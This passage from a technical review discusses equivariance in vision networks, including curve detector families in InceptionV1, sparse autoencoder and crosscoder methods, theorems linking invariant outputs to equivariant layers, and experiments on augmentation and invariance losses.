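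Sometimes one circuit directly follows the other. Channels for colour and for black and white first combine into oriented detectors with colour on one side and black and white on the other. The next step combines these into detectors for a black-and-white centre surrounded by colour, or the reverse. These final detectors have no orientation, so the oriented ones are only an intermediate stage in computing them.

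Mirroring works the same way, but each family has two members. Detectors for a human to the left or right of an animal have mirrored weights. Human detectors excite them on one side and inhibit them on the other, while other detectors, mainly for dogs, do the opposite. Detectors for left-facing and right-facing dogs' heads feed a detector that responds to either pose. Mirroring the photograph swaps the responses of these two inputs, and if their weights are also mirror images, their total stays the same.

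### Connections between two oriented families

When both the input and output detectors have an orientation, the weights between them depend on the difference in their orientations. A later curve detector has positive weights from earlier detectors with the same orientation, placed along the curve, and negative weights from those with the opposite orientation. For the next detector in the later family, the orientations of these inputs and their spatial arrangement both rotate.

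For example, the four curve detectors from the first section could feed a later family in which each detector takes the earlier response at its own orientation and subtracts the one at the opposite orientation. A curve at 0 degrees gives earlier responses of (1.0, 0.2, 0.0, 0.2), so the later responses are (1.0, 0, −1.0, 0) before ReLU and (1.0, 0, 0, 0) after it. Turning the curve by 90 degrees shifts both the earlier and later responses by one place. The subtraction also suppresses echoes. If the earlier responses were (1.0, 0, 0.3, 0), where the 0.3 is an echo at 180 degrees, the later responses after ReLU would be (0.7, 0, 0, 0). This may be why the detectors in mixed3b have no echoes while those in the layer before do.

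The general rule is that the weight from a to b equals the weight from T(a) to T(b), where T replaces a detector with its rotated copy. Suppose the earlier family is equivariant, so that T(a) responds to the rotated image as a did to the original, with r(a). The total for T(b) after the rotation is then

Σ_a W(T(a) → T(b)) r(a) = Σ_a W(a → b) r(a),

which is the total for b before the rotation. The later family is therefore equivariant too, and an approximate version of the rule gives approximate equivariance.

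Hue follows a similar rule. A channel for a coloured spot receives positive weights from earlier channels with the same hue, negative weights from those with slightly different hues, and weights near zero from those with very different hues. Families can also be equivariant to one change and invariant to another. For example, a line detector receives positive weights from colour contrasts across the line and negative weights from perpendicular contrasts, whatever the hues. The same detector still responds when the colours change, but a different one responds when the line is rotated.

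Olah and colleagues chose units with especially clear weights to illustrate the curve and hue circuits, and say that other units have more complex connections. The examples show how equivariance can pass from layer to layer, but not how many of the network's weights follow the rule.

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) tests the account of the curve detectors by rebuilding them. The researchers worked out from the weights how InceptionV1 combines lines and edges to detect curves, then set the weights of a new network by hand using the same main ideas. The hand-built detectors responded to synthetic curves roughly as the trained ones did, across a range of radii and orientations. This shows that the proposed mechanism is enough to produce the tuning. It is weaker evidence about details the hand-built version leaves out, such as the sensitivity to tiny changes.

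### A network with 16 forced copies

Networks with built-in equivariance satisfy the rule about weights exactly, as Cohen and Welling's do for quarter turns. Olah and colleagues trained such a network to check their description of InceptionV1. The network was loosely modelled on InceptionV1, but half of its channels had to come in sets of 16 rotated copies and the other half had to be invariant to rotation. If each family in InceptionV1 consists of rotated copies of one detector, as it appears to, similar patterns should be found in the sets of 16.

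In the layer corresponding to mixed3b, they found counterparts of several large families: detectors for curves, for the boundaries of objects, for fur parting in a particular direction and for divots, which are sharp curves that stick out. The design guaranteed 16 rotated copies of each pattern but did not determine which patterns the network would learn, so the test could have failed if the network had learned different ones. The researchers regard the match as a successful prediction, and it counts against the worry that wishful thinking had led them to group unrelated channels.

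They call the network's test accuracy "abysmal" and say they did not try to tune the network. Because its accuracy is so poor, the network may not show what an accurate equivariant classifier would learn. We can't tell whether forcing the copies lowered the accuracy, because there was no comparable network without them. They also judged the match between patterns by eye.

### Sparse autoencoders and the missing members

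Cammarata and colleagues expected to understand the curve family in a week but spent months on it. Later methods try to automate parts of this work. They also address superposition, in which a network represents a pattern by a combination of channels. Inspecting channels can't solve this problem, because a family member that seems missing might be present without having a channel of its own.

In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers. Each autoencoder feature corresponds to a direction in the space of a layer's responses at one position. In mixed3b, the autoencoder had eight times as many features as there were channels in the branch where the curve detectors are concentrated.

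Gorton tested the resulting features with the synthetic curves from 2020. Some closely matched the known curve detectors, and others responded to orientations between those detectors, where no single channel responds. The tuning curves are good evidence for these new features because the autoencoder's training used no synthetic curves or information about rotation.

One double curve detector split mainly into three features, one for each of its two curves and a third that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was an artefact and trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As the penalty increased, the maximum response of the double feature fell and the maximum responses of the single-curve features rose. This supports the suspicion, but it also means that the members of a family depend partly on the autoencoder's settings. Gorton describes the work as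 a very early report that gives examples without a systematic evaluation.

### Group crosscoders

A standard autoencoder finds the members of a family separately and does not indicate that they belong together. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) includes the transformations in training. For each image, Gorton recorded mixed3b's responses at one position in 32 versions of the image (16 rotations and the mirror image of each), tracking that position as the image turned. The crosscoder takes only the responses to the original image as input and learns to predict all 32 sets.

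Each learned feature therefore has a vector of 32 blocks. One block describes the layer's response when the pattern is in its original position, and each of the others describes the response after one of the transformations. Rotating a feature amounts to moving its blocks around. Gorton measures how closely two features i and j are related by

S_ij = the maximum over all g of cos(v_i, g v_j),

where v_i and v_j are their vectors and g rearranges the blocks.

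In a small example with one channel and four rotations, each block is a single number. Suppose one curve feature has the vector (1.0, 0.2, 0.0, 0.2) and another has (0.2, 1.0, 0.2, 0.0). Their ordinary cosine is 0.4/1.08 = 0.37, but cyclically shifting the first vector's blocks by one place makes it equal to the second, so S is 1 and the two features are rotated copies.

On a two-dimensional map based on S, the crosscoder's features formed clusters that largely matched the families known from manual inspection. Features from a standard autoencoder formed less distinct groups. However, the map of the standard features used ordinary cosine similarity, which treats rotated copies as different, so some of the improvement may come from the similarity measure rather than the crosscoder.

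The blocks also show a pattern's symmetry. If two blocks are alike, the layer responds the same way to both versions of the pattern. Gorton compared the blocks of three features with decreasing curvature. As expected, the blocks for a curve feature matched only after a full turn, while those for a line feature also matched after half a turn. The validation consists of these three examples and the visual agreement between the clusters and the known families.

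### Equivariant sparse autoencoders

Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, represent a family by a single feature. They train the autoencoder to give an image and its rotated versions the same feature values, and to use those values to reconstruct the responses to the unrotated image. A separate matrix, fitted as in Lenc and Vedaldi's method, then converts the reconstructed responses into the responses to the image after a quarter turn. Applying the matrix p times gives the responses after p quarter turns. A group crosscoder needs a new block for every transformation, while this method needs only one matrix for rotations and a second for flips.

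The method depends on M being accurate. Erdogan and Lucic report R², the share of variance that the predictions explain, and compare it with the R² from leaving the responses unchanged. The last column of the table, calculated from the first two, shows the share of the remaining error that M removes. The figures are for quarter turns.

| Network and images | R² with M | R² if unchanged | Error removed |
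|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional autoencoder, drawn shapes | 0.993 | 0.176 | 99% |
| Fully connected autoencoder, drawn shapes | 0.998 | 0.668 | 99% |
| Vision transformer, drawn shapes | 0.981 | 0.950 | 62% |
| Galaxy classifier, galaxies | 0.942 | 0.908 | 37% |
| Blood-cell transformer, blood cells | 0.883 | 0.777 | 48% |

R² is high for all the networks, but in the three larger ones the responses barely change under rotation, and M predicts only about a third to two thirds of that change. The assumption of one linear map is well supported for the two small networks and less well supported for the others.

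Erdogan and Lucic first tested the features on artificial data with known components. As the number of components grew relative to the number of dimensions, their autoencoders recovered the components better than standard autoencoders did, but reconstructed the data less accurately. The data followed the method's assumptions exactly, so the result shows that the method works when those assumptions hold.

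On real responses, simple classifiers were trained on the features to identify four types of galaxy and 18 types of blood cell. The equivariant versions gave the best results of the methods compared, which included group crosscoders. The types do not depend on orientation, so features trained to ignore rotation have a natural advantage in this test. The equivariant versions' reconstructions were generally worse than those of standard autoencoders on both datasets.

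In the tests on drawn shapes, classifiers also had to identify orientation, using reconstructions that M had rotated back. Truly invariant features don't encode the rotation, so the number of quarter turns has to be supplied separately. Some of the classifiers' accuracy on orientation may therefore come from that number rather than from the features.

The user chooses the group of transformations beforehand, so the method does not discover which transformations matter. Its tests measure how useful the features are and do not check for known families such as the curve detectors in InceptionV1.

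### Whole families as blocks

The most recent method, from *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026), uses no list of transformations. It replaces the single directions of a sparse autoencoder with blocks of several directions. Only a few blocks can be active at once, but the response within an active block can vary freely. The length of that response measures how strongly a pattern is present, and its direction shows which version of the pattern it is. The family of four curve detectors gives the same two pieces of information through the size of the largest response and which detector produces it.

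They first generated data by adding up points from known shapes, such as circles and spheres. Their three versions of the method recovered 93% to 97% of the variance of each shape, compared with 53% for a standard sparse autoencoder, which split shapes among several features. *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry*, a post from Goodfire, the interpretability company where several of the researchers work, describes the same limitation. No single feature covers a curved shape, although a group of features can reconstruct it.

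When the method was applied to InceptionV1, one block stayed active for synthetic curves at every orientation. Fel and colleagues conclude that the separate channels and the features Gorton found are both partial views of one continuous structure, and that the number of curve features depends on the method used to find them. If so, the gaps in the family would matter less, because no particular set of preferred orientations would be fundamental.

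The researchers gave the block 16 dimensions and examined how it used them. As a curve rotates through a full circle, the block's response traces a closed path, which they split into waves that repeat once, twice, three times or more per turn. The first three waves accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variance. Enough waves can describe any closed path, so they compared the result with a null baseline and reported that it was far from random.

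Several waves would also appear if the block just collected a family of ordinary bell-shaped detectors. The responses of the four curve detectors already contain two waves. As the curve moves through the four orientations, the wave that repeats once per turn accounts for 85% of the variance in their responses, and the wave that repeats twice accounts for 15%. The waves therefore do not show that the network encodes orientation differently from the family described in 2020.

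The waves lead to a simple M_g. If each wave has its own plane within the block, turning the curve by 20 degrees moves the response 20 degrees along the first wave's cycle, 40 along the second's and 60 along the third's. One linear map can make all three shifts, and a similar map exists for every angle. Reordering ten channels works only for multiples of 36 degrees, and only if the channels are evenly spaced in orientation. So far the evidence for this smoother form of equivariance comes from synthetic curves. A test with rotated photographs would show whether the same map works for natural images.

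Fel and colleagues also suggest that the second wave explains why some families repeat after 180 degrees. Olah and colleagues had a simpler explanation, that the patterns look the same when rotated by 180 degrees. A line detector must repeat after 180 degrees whether or not it takes its input from the curve block, so deciding between the explanations would require tracing the detector's weights.

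## Does an invariant output imply equivariant layers?

In InceptionV1, curve detectors exchange responses when the image rotates. A circle detector adds up these responses, which makes it invariant to rotation. A network can also give an invariant output without equivariant layers. Its hidden responses to an image and to a transformed copy may not be related by any simple rule, as long as the later weights map both to the same output.

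Two small networks show the difference. Each takes two numbers, a and b, and the transformation swaps them, like mirroring an image of two pixels. The edge network has the hidden units ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a), and its output is their sum. The sum network has four hidden units,

ReLU(2a + b), ReLU(−2a − b), ReLU(a), ReLU(−a),

with output weights 1, −1, −1 and 1. Because ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z for every number z, its output is (2a + b) − a = a + b.

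| Network | Hidden responses to (5, 2) | Hidden responses to (2, 5) | Output for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge network | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 3 |
| Sum network | 12, 0, 5, 0 | 9, 0, 2, 0 | 7 |

In the edge network, the swap exchanges the two hidden responses, and the output pools them. In the sum network, no reordering turns 12, 0, 5, 0 into 9, 0, 2, 0, and no linear map turns the responses to every input into the responses to its swapped version. The responses to (1, −1) equal the responses to (1, 0) minus those to (0, 1). A linear map that is correct for (1, 0) and (0, 1) would therefore give −1, 0, −1, 0 for the swapped input (−1, 1), which is impossible because ReLU outputs are never negative. A non-linear map exists because the four responses determine a and b, but such a map exists for any invertible representation.

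Kvinge and colleagues prove that an invariant output does not imply equivariant layers, using a network that averages two numbers. Its first stage doubles the first number, and its second stage adds the result to twice the second number and divides by 4. The output is invariant to swapping the inputs, but neither stage is equivariant if M_g must also be a plain swap. The example depends on that restriction, because the first stage is equivariant if M_g can be the linear map that sends (p, q) to (2q, p/2). They also prove that if the output of one stage is exactly invariant, the output of every later stage is too.

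### Where equivariant layers follow, and where they do not

For some networks, an invariant output forces the hidden units to exchange responses. One example is the output ReLU(2a + b) + ReLU(a + 2b), which stays the same when a and b are swapped. The slope of ReLU changes at zero, so the output bends along each line where a hidden unit switches on. Because the output is invariant, the swap must map each of these lines onto a line where the output also bends. It maps 2a + b = 0 onto a + 2b = 0, so the two units exchange responses. For example, the input (5, 2) gives responses of 12 and 9, and (2, 5) gives 9 and 12.

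Bökman and Kahl prove algebraically that an invariant output implies an equivariant hidden layer in networks with one hidden layer, as many hidden units as inputs, and an invertible matrix of first-layer weights. They scale the output weights to 1 or −1, which loses no generality if none is zero. If the output is invariant, the transformation must permute the hidden units, and only among those whose output weights have the same sign. They prove a similar result for equivariant outputs, where the hidden responses may also be multiplied by positive numbers.

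This result does not apply to the sum network because that network has four hidden units for two inputs. Its units come in opposite pairs whose bends cancel, so the output has no bends for the swap to map onto one another.

Bökman and Kahl's own counterexample is simpler. It gives an output weight of 0 to the unit from the first section that outputs only the first input number and so has no M_g. The network's output is then always 0, and therefore invariant. Setting the unit's input weights to 0 as well gives a network that computes the same function with equivariant layers. Bökman and Kahl show that such a replacement is always possible for a swap of two inputs when the network has two hidden units and one output, but they could not settle the general case.

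A network that is too small to compute an invariant function exactly may do better without equivariant layers. One example is a network with a single ReLU hidden unit and no biases that has to compute |x|, which stays the same when x changes sign. If the layers must be equivariant to this sign change, the hidden weight has to be 0, so the network always outputs 0. Its average error on the inputs −2, −1, 1 and 2 is then 1.5. The non-equivariant network ReLU(x) is correct for the positive inputs, so its average error is 0.75. With two hidden units, an equivariant network can compute |x| exactly as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

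Bökman and Kahl also describe a case closer to real images. Suppose every image in a class contains both a shape and its mirror image. A network that detects the shape in one orientation with a single filter, then averages over all positions, gives the same output when such an image is mirrored. Mirroring an image with only one copy of the shape would change the output. The network is therefore invariant on its data but not in general, and its layer is not equivariant. They suggest that textures may work like this, since a photograph of an elephant usually shows its skin pattern in several orientations. A small network may do better by detecting several textures than by detecting one texture in every orientation.

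### A theorem for identifiable networks

Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) prove a much more general result in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, assuming that the network's weights are identifiable. This means that any other weights that compute the same function differ only by a symmetry of the hidden layers. For most networks, this symmetry is a reordering of the units, sometimes with a change of sign or scale. For example, exchanging two hidden units together with their output weights leaves the function unchanged.

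For an invariant output, the proof works as follows:

1. Let W be the matrix of first-layer weights. Feeding the network gx instead of x has the same effect as replacing W with Wg and feeding it x.
2. The output is invariant, so the network with weights Wg computes the same function as the original.
3. By identifiability, the two sets of weights differ only by a reordering P of the hidden units, so Wg = PW.
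4. The first layer's responses to gx are therefore its responses to x, reordered by P.

The later layers have the same weights in both networks, so each of them must also turn a reordering of its inputs into a reordering of its outputs, which makes every layer equivariant.

Idle and duplicate units break identifiability, because some of their weights can change without affecting the output. Shahverdi and colleagues therefore require only that the weights be identifiable once such units are removed, which they call weak identifiability. Even so, a network with an invariant output can have a hidden layer that isn't equivariant. In their example, the hidden units are σ(a + b) and σ(2a + 3b), where σ is the activation function, and the output weights are −2 and 0. The output, −2σ(a + b), stays the same when a and b are swapped, but the hidden layer isn't equivariant because no unit computes σ(3a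 + 2b). Replacing the idle second unit's weights, 2 and 3, with zeros leaves the function unchanged and makes both layers equivariant.

This is why the general claim is only that some set of weights computing the same function has equivariant layers. Training may find a different set. An idle unit doesn't affect the output, but it lowers any equivariance score that averages over the units in its layer.

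Mathematicians have proved the required kind of identifiability for networks of fully connected layers with some activation functions, including the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) and certain powers. The question remains open for deep ReLU networks. One obstacle is the identity ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z, which the sum network uses to pass a number through the hidden layer unchanged. An equivariant network with the hidden units ReLU(a), ReLU(−a), ReLU(b) and ReLU(−b) also computes a + b, so the sum network does not contradict the conjecture that suitable weights always exist. But it shows that a ReLU network can be exactly invariant, with no idle units, and still lack equivariant layers.

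The theorem also does not cover skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output and are used in ResNets and transformers. Identifiability is known only in simplified cases of attention, the operation that lets image patches in a transformer affect one another. The theorem also does not determine which reordering each layer uses. Most importantly for trained networks, it assumes exact equivariance on every possible input. It gives no bound on how far the layers can depart from equivariance when the output is only nearly invariant, or invariant only on realistic images.

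Shahverdi and colleagues illustrate the theorem with small networks trained on CIFAR10 photographs. During the second half of training, they penalized outputs that were not equivariant to mirroring. With tanh in the first layer, most filters in that layer were mirror-symmetric or had a mirrored copy, sometimes with the sign reversed. These are the symmetries that identifiability allows for tanh. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that satisfies the same identity, many filters instead had a copy with the sign reversed and no mirroring. This was most common in a network trained to reproduce its input, which benefits from passing numbers through unchanged. In another network, two of eight attention heads (parallel copies of the attention operation) swapped patterns when the image was mirrored. These examples are qualitative, but they are consistent with the theory both where its assumptions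 hold and where they fail.

### Merging a network with its mirror image

Theory does not settle the question for ReLU networks. Bökman and Kahl conjecture that most convolutional networks end up close to networks with built-in mirror equivariance when they are trained on data in which an image and its mirror image are equally likely.

The argument compares an untrained network with a copy whose filters are all mirrored. If the original trains on a sequence of photographs and the copy trains on the mirrored sequence, the copy remains the mirror image of the original throughout. Both sequences are equally likely, so both networks are equally likely results of training. Entezari and colleagues had conjectured in 2022 that the channels of most trained networks can be reordered so that averaging the weights of two networks does not reduce accuracy. If this holds for a network and its mirror image,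 some reordering of channels should bring the mirrored filters close to the originals. Each filter would then be roughly symmetric or have a mirrored partner, as mirror equivariance requires.

The test follows the argument. Bökman and Kahl mirror a network's filters, match the channels of the two versions by comparing their responses to training images, and average the weights. The measure, which they call the GCNN barrier, is the share of accuracy lost:

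barrier = (average accuracy of the two networks − accuracy of the merged network) / average accuracy of the two networks.

If both networks classify 90% of images correctly and the merged one 86.4%, the barrier is 4%. A network with exactly equivariant layers would have a barrier of 0, because its mirrored and reordered weights equal the original ones. The table gives results for VGG-11, a convolutional network, on CIFAR10. The invariance error is the distance between the outputs for an image and its mirror image, divided by the average length of those outputs.

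| Training | Accuracy | Invariance error | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mirrored images added | 87.9% | 0.41 | 5.0% |
| Mirrored images added | 90.1% | 0.28 | 4.0% |
| Mirrored images and an invariance loss | 89.2% | 0.06 | 0.2% |
| Mirror equivariance built in | 89.9% | 0.00 | 0.1% |

The invariance loss penalises only differences between the outputs for an image and its mirror image, yet it almost eliminates the barrier. So in these networks, an almost invariant output came with almost equivariant layers. Nearly every first-layer filter was symmetric or had a mirrored counterpart.

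Augmentation alone had a much smaller effect, lowering the barrier by one percentage point. Merging two separately trained VGG-11 networks gave a barrier of only 5.1%, which leaves a narrow range in which the measure can detect partial equivariance.

The contrast is clearer for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, where merging a network with its mirror image lowered accuracy by 2.9 or 4.4 percentage points, depending on the training recipe. An earlier study had found a drop of 20 points for two separately trained networks. Training with an invariance loss again reduced the barrier, to 0.5%.

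Four ResNet-50 networks trained without labels fit the pattern less well. They were trained to respond similarly to altered versions of an image, including mirrored ones, and three of them had lower invariance errors than the two networks trained with labels. But all four had barriers between 8% and 17%, compared with 3.8% and 5.5% for the two trained with labels, so a more invariant output does not reliably mean more nearly equivariant layers. Networks trained without labels may also be harder to merge for other reasons. A comparison with pairs of such networks trained separately could have checked this.

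Part of the remaining error comes from the width of the images. If a row has four positions and a layer keeps every second one, it keeps positions 1 and 3, but after mirroring it keeps what were originally positions 4 and 2. With five positions, it keeps 1, 3 and 5 in both cases. ResNet-50 usually receives images 224 pixels wide. With an invariance loss, increasing the width to 225 reduced the barrier from 0.5% to less than 0.01%. Without that loss, the same change raised the barrier from 3.8% to 5.6%, so the larger width does not help every network.

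Bökman and Kahl tested only mirroring, and their method of matching channels sometimes fails even for networks whose matching channels are known. Their evidence is strong for networks trained with an invariance loss and weaker for those trained with ordinary augmentation.

### Does augmentation make the layers equivariant?

Kvinge and colleagues reach a more negative conclusion. They trained ten ordinary convolutional networks and ten steerable ones on randomly rotated handwritten digits. Every network classified over 98% of test digits correctly. They measured whether each channel's map rotates with the image, allowing for the known way that rotation exchanges channels in the steerable networks.

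The steerable networks were much more equivariant on this measure. In the ordinary networks, the scores of the hidden layers jumped slightly at the start of training and then changed little, while the final representation and the output became more invariant. Kvinge and colleagues conclude that augmentation does not tend to produce invariance through equivariant layers, and that most of the invariance seems to come from the final layers.

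This measure misses cases where a network learns to exchange responses between channels, so Kvinge and colleagues also searched for rotated copies among the weights of AlexNet networks trained on digits. They took a slice of a filter (its weights for one input channel), rotated it by multiples of 90 degrees, and recorded its distance to the most similar slice in any other filter. This distance is zero in a network with built-in equivariance, but in the ordinary networks it stayed above zero and did not fall during training, with or without augmentation.

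They describe this check as preliminary and say that it does not rule out learned exchanges of channels. Approximate copies would also give a distance above zero, and the distance grows with the size of the weights, so its absolute value is hard to interpret. A layer also contains so many small slices that some will resemble one another by chance before training, which leaves less room for the distance to fall during training.

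Later measurements seem to contradict this conclusion. The table compares them with Kvinge and colleagues' main test and adds Bruintjes and colleagues' experiment on rotated digits.

| Study | Images and transformation | What counts as equivariance | Effect of augmentation or training on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kvinge and colleagues | Digits, rotations by 45° steps | Each channel's map rotates | Little change in hidden layers during training |
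| Bruintjes and colleagues | Digits, quarter turns | The rotated map matches any channel | No clear change in early and middle layers |
| Bruintjes and colleagues | Small photographs, shifts | The shifted map matches any channel | Rises from the middle of the network onwards |
| Bökman and Kahl | Small photographs, mirroring | One reordering of channels aligns all layers | Barrier falls from 5.0% to 4.0% |
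| *SEIS* | Small photographs, small rotations, shifts and rescaling together | Patterns of positions remain correlated | Rises in deep layers |
| Schlesinger and colleagues | Several tasks, rotations | Similarities between inputs stay the same | Rises in the final layer on most tasks |

The digit experiment by Bruintjes and colleagues is the closest to Kvinge and colleagues' test. They trained three seven-layer convolutional networks: one on upright digits, one on digits rotated by random quarter turns, and one on the same rotated digits with labels that also included the rotation. They left out 0, 1, 6 and 8 because, for example, an 8 looks much the same after a half turn. Rotation equivariance was about the same in all three networks in the early and middle layers, and differed only near the output. This agrees with Kvinge and colleagues' result, even though the measure in the digit experiment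 allows channels to exchange responses.

The same experiment shows that equivariance need not come from augmentation. In the early and middle layers, the equivariance score was much higher than the invariance score, even for upright digits. Bruintjes and colleagues interpret this as a sign that different channels contain rotated versions of the same feature. Taking the best match inflates the score, but the effect should be similar in all three networks, so it does not explain why they scored alike.

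The studies that found an increase in equivariance mostly tested other transformations or later layers. Convolution already makes whole channels roughly equivariant to shifts, so training on shifted images only has to preserve or improve that equivariance, rather than create rotated detectors. Bruintjes and colleagues found no sign that the channels they measured exchange responses under shifts. The increase that Schlesinger and colleagues measured in the final layer may partly be greater invariance, which Kvinge and colleagues also found there.

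The baselines also differ. Bruintjes and colleagues, *SEIS*, and Schlesinger and colleagues compared networks trained with and without augmentation. In their main test, Kvinge and colleagues trained every network with augmentation and compared each one with itself earlier in training. That test can't show whether training on upright digits makes the layers less equivariant, in which case a flat curve under augmentation would be an improvement over training without it.

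The findings therefore mostly do not conflict. Two studies with different measures found that augmentation with rotated digits had no clear effect on the early and middle layers. Augmentation with small shifts and combined transformations of photographs does raise equivariance scores in later layers. The disagreement comes from applying either finding to augmentation in general. It is still unknown how rotated training images affect families of detectors in networks trained on photographs. Researchers could test this directly by training the same network with and without rotated photographs, giving each channel one fixed partner for all images, and comparing the scores with those of shuffled pairs.

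### Robust accuracy without invariant units

*Robustness to Transformations Across Categories* trained networks on transformed images from only some categories, then measured their accuracy on transformed images from all categories. If the hidden responses to an image and its transformed copy are the same, a network that recognises the original must also recognise the copy, whatever its category. An exactly equivariant network that pools over the copies would also pass this test, but a network that learns a separate solution for each category might fail.

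They trained AlexNet to recognise faces and ResNet-18 to recognise the objects in ImageNet, with up to 12 transformations such as blurring, noise and rotation. When few categories had transformed training images, the networks recognised transformed images from those categories very well but failed on those from other categories. As the number of categories with transformed training images grew, accuracy on the remaining categories improved. The improvement was large for colour changes and blurring, but only a few percentage points for rotation.

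To measure the invariance of a unit directly, they scaled its responses so that the largest was 1 and computed

h(x) = 1 − |f(gx) − f(x)| / (f(gx) + f(x)),

averaged over the images that activate the unit in either version, so that silence does not count as invariance. A change from 0.8 to 0.6 gives 1 − 0.2/1.4 = 0.86, and a change from 0.8 to 0 gives 0. The researchers chose the threshold for activity by switching units off. Removing all units below it lowered accuracy by about 1% at most, although they made up 80% to 90% of the units for a typical image.

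In the layer before the output, invariance rose with the number of categories that had transformed training images. Invariance was almost the same for categories with and without these images, unless very few categories had them. The increase was about twice as large for local transformations such as blurring as for geometric ones such as rotation. Across networks, invariance correlated with accuracy on categories without transformed training images, but accuracy on the other categories could be high even when invariance was low.

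The experiment's design partly explains the lack of invariance when few categories are transformed. If only one person's photographs are blurred in training, blur identifies that person, so a network that ignored it would lose useful information. The researchers found this shortcut in the networks' errors. When networks misclassified transformed images from other categories, they mostly assigned them to the categories they had seen transformed. A network that uses this shortcut classifies that person's blurred photographs accurately only because it has learned to detect blur.

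The rotation result is harder to explain this way, because invariance stayed comparatively low even when most categories had rotated training images. Some units in these networks responded mainly to rotated images, some mainly to upright ones, and many fell in between. These scores do not rule out equivariance, because a family of rotated detectors, each responding to only some orientations, could produce the same spread. The poor accuracy on categories without rotated training images is better evidence that the networks did not pool rotated copies of general features.

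### Learned invariance away from the training data

A network's output can stay the same when its training images are transformed and still change when other inputs are transformed. *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying* (Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues, 2023) compared three small fully connected networks, all trained on transformed handwritten digits. The first applied the same weights to every transformed version of an input and pooled the results, which guarantees invariance. The second had no such design and relied on the augmented training data. The third was like the second but also had an invariance loss.

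They compared the networks' saliency maps, which show how strongly the output depends on each pixel. The similarity score is the average cosine between an original image's map and its transformed copy's map, after undoing the transformation on the copy's map.

| Network | Accuracy, quarter turns | Saliency similarity | Accuracy, shifts | Saliency similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights and pooling | 94.6% | 1.00 | 96.6% | 1.00 |
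| Augmentation only | 94.0% | 0.17 | 96.2% | 0.57 |
| Augmentation and invariance loss | 87.9% | 0.95 | 93.1% | 0.95 |

The network trained with augmentation alone was almost as accurate as the one with guaranteed invariance, but it relied on very different pixels when a digit was rotated. Moskalev and colleagues conclude that it had learned separate features for each orientation.

The low similarity of 0.17 also shows that the output itself is not invariant near the data, because small changes to the pixels affect the outputs for the original and the rotated copy differently. If f(gx) = f(x) for every x, a small change to one pixel of the original would affect the output exactly as much as the same change to the corresponding pixel of the copy. A saliency map that measures these effects would then rotate with the image, and the similarity would be 1 whatever the hidden layers do. The score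 therefore does not directly measure whether the layers are equivariant.

This makes learned invariance fragile. Moskalev and colleagues report that it deteriorated rapidly when the inputs differed from the training data, but that networks trained with the extra loss kept their invariance even under a severe change. Relying on learned invariance also limits what the theorem by Shahverdi and colleagues can establish about a network, since the theorem requires the output to be equivariant on every input, and learned invariance doesn't meet that condition.

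Kvinge and colleagues found a milder decline. They trained networks on rotated digits, then tested them on noisy, blurred and inverted digits, characters from other alphabets, and greyscale photographs. On these images, the augmented networks' final representations were still much more invariant than those of untrained networks and only slightly less invariant than those of steerable networks. Because the measure divides by the typical distance between different images, part of the augmented networks' advantage may come from separating those images more widely. Kvinge and colleagues also warn that apparent invariance on very unfamiliar images may only mean that the network responds weakly to any change, as untrained networks tend to.

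An invariance loss can also encourage such insensitivity. Moskalev and colleagues prove that, for a network with a single weight matrix, minimising the difference between the outputs for x and gx never increases the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch an input. For example, a network that outputs 2a + b gives 7 for the training input (3, 1) and 5 for the swapped input (1, 3). Minimising the difference changes the weights from (2, 1) to (1.5, 1.5), and both outputs become 6. The length of the weight vector, which is the largest stretch here, falls from 2.24 to 2.12.

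Moskalev and colleagues use this effect, which they call spectral decay, to explain why the invariance loss reduced accuracy. Their proof does not show that the network becomes less sensitive to every change. In the example, raising both inputs by 1 increases the output by 3 both before and after the adjustment. They report a similar loss of sensitivity in experiments with non-linear networks, which supports the explanation beyond the case they prove.

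The drop in accuracy from an invariance loss varies widely. In the fully connected networks, the loss lowered accuracy by 6.1 percentage points for quarter turns and 3.1 for shifts. In Bökman and Kahl's convolutional networks, it lowered accuracy by less than one point for mirroring, and not at all when they introduced it after the first fifth of training. The networks, transformations and strength of the invariance loss all differed, so the comparison does not show which of them affects accuracy most.

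## What may an interpreter claim from each result?

Suppose a unit has a normalised variance (NV) of 0.005 when images are either upright or turned by 90 degrees, so its response depends far more on the image than on the rotation. An interpreter may claim that this unit's response barely changes under the rotations tested, on images like those tested. The score does not show that the layer ignores rotation, or that the unit represents some object in any orientation.

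### Invariant units and lost information

A layer can contain an invariant unit and still preserve all the information in its input. For example, mirroring an image of two pixels, a and b, swaps their values. If one unit computes a + b and another computes a − b, the first is invariant to mirroring and the second changes sign, but their outputs together determine both pixels.

A layer can retain information about a transformation even when every unit is almost invariant to it. Suppose the responses of 1,000 units vary independently between images, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a quarter turn raises every response by 0.1. Each unit's NV is then 0.005. The sum of the responses rises by 100, while its standard deviation between images is only about 32. Using a threshold halfway between the two average sums, one could classify images as upright or turned with about 94% accuracy.

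Before claiming that a layer has lost information about a transformation, an interpreter should train a classifier to identify the transformation from the layer's whole representation. If the classifier succeeds on new images, the claim is false, but failure is weaker evidence because a classifier that is more flexible or trained on more data might succeed. The classifier should take the layer's own responses as input. Erdogan and Lucic note that classifiers often do better on these than on the output of a sparse autoencoder, so a failure on that output may be due to the autoencoder rather than the layer.

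### Does the unit represent an object?

A claim about what a unit represents also needs evidence from images that do not show the object. *Building high-level features using large scale unsupervised learning* (2011) reports that one neuron "indeed learns the concept of faces". Its evidence is the 48 test images that activated the neuron most and one image computed to maximise the neuron's response. The paper acknowledges that the top images may partly reflect noise and that the computation may stop at a local optimum. Both checks cover only the strongest responses, so they do not show what else activates the neuron.

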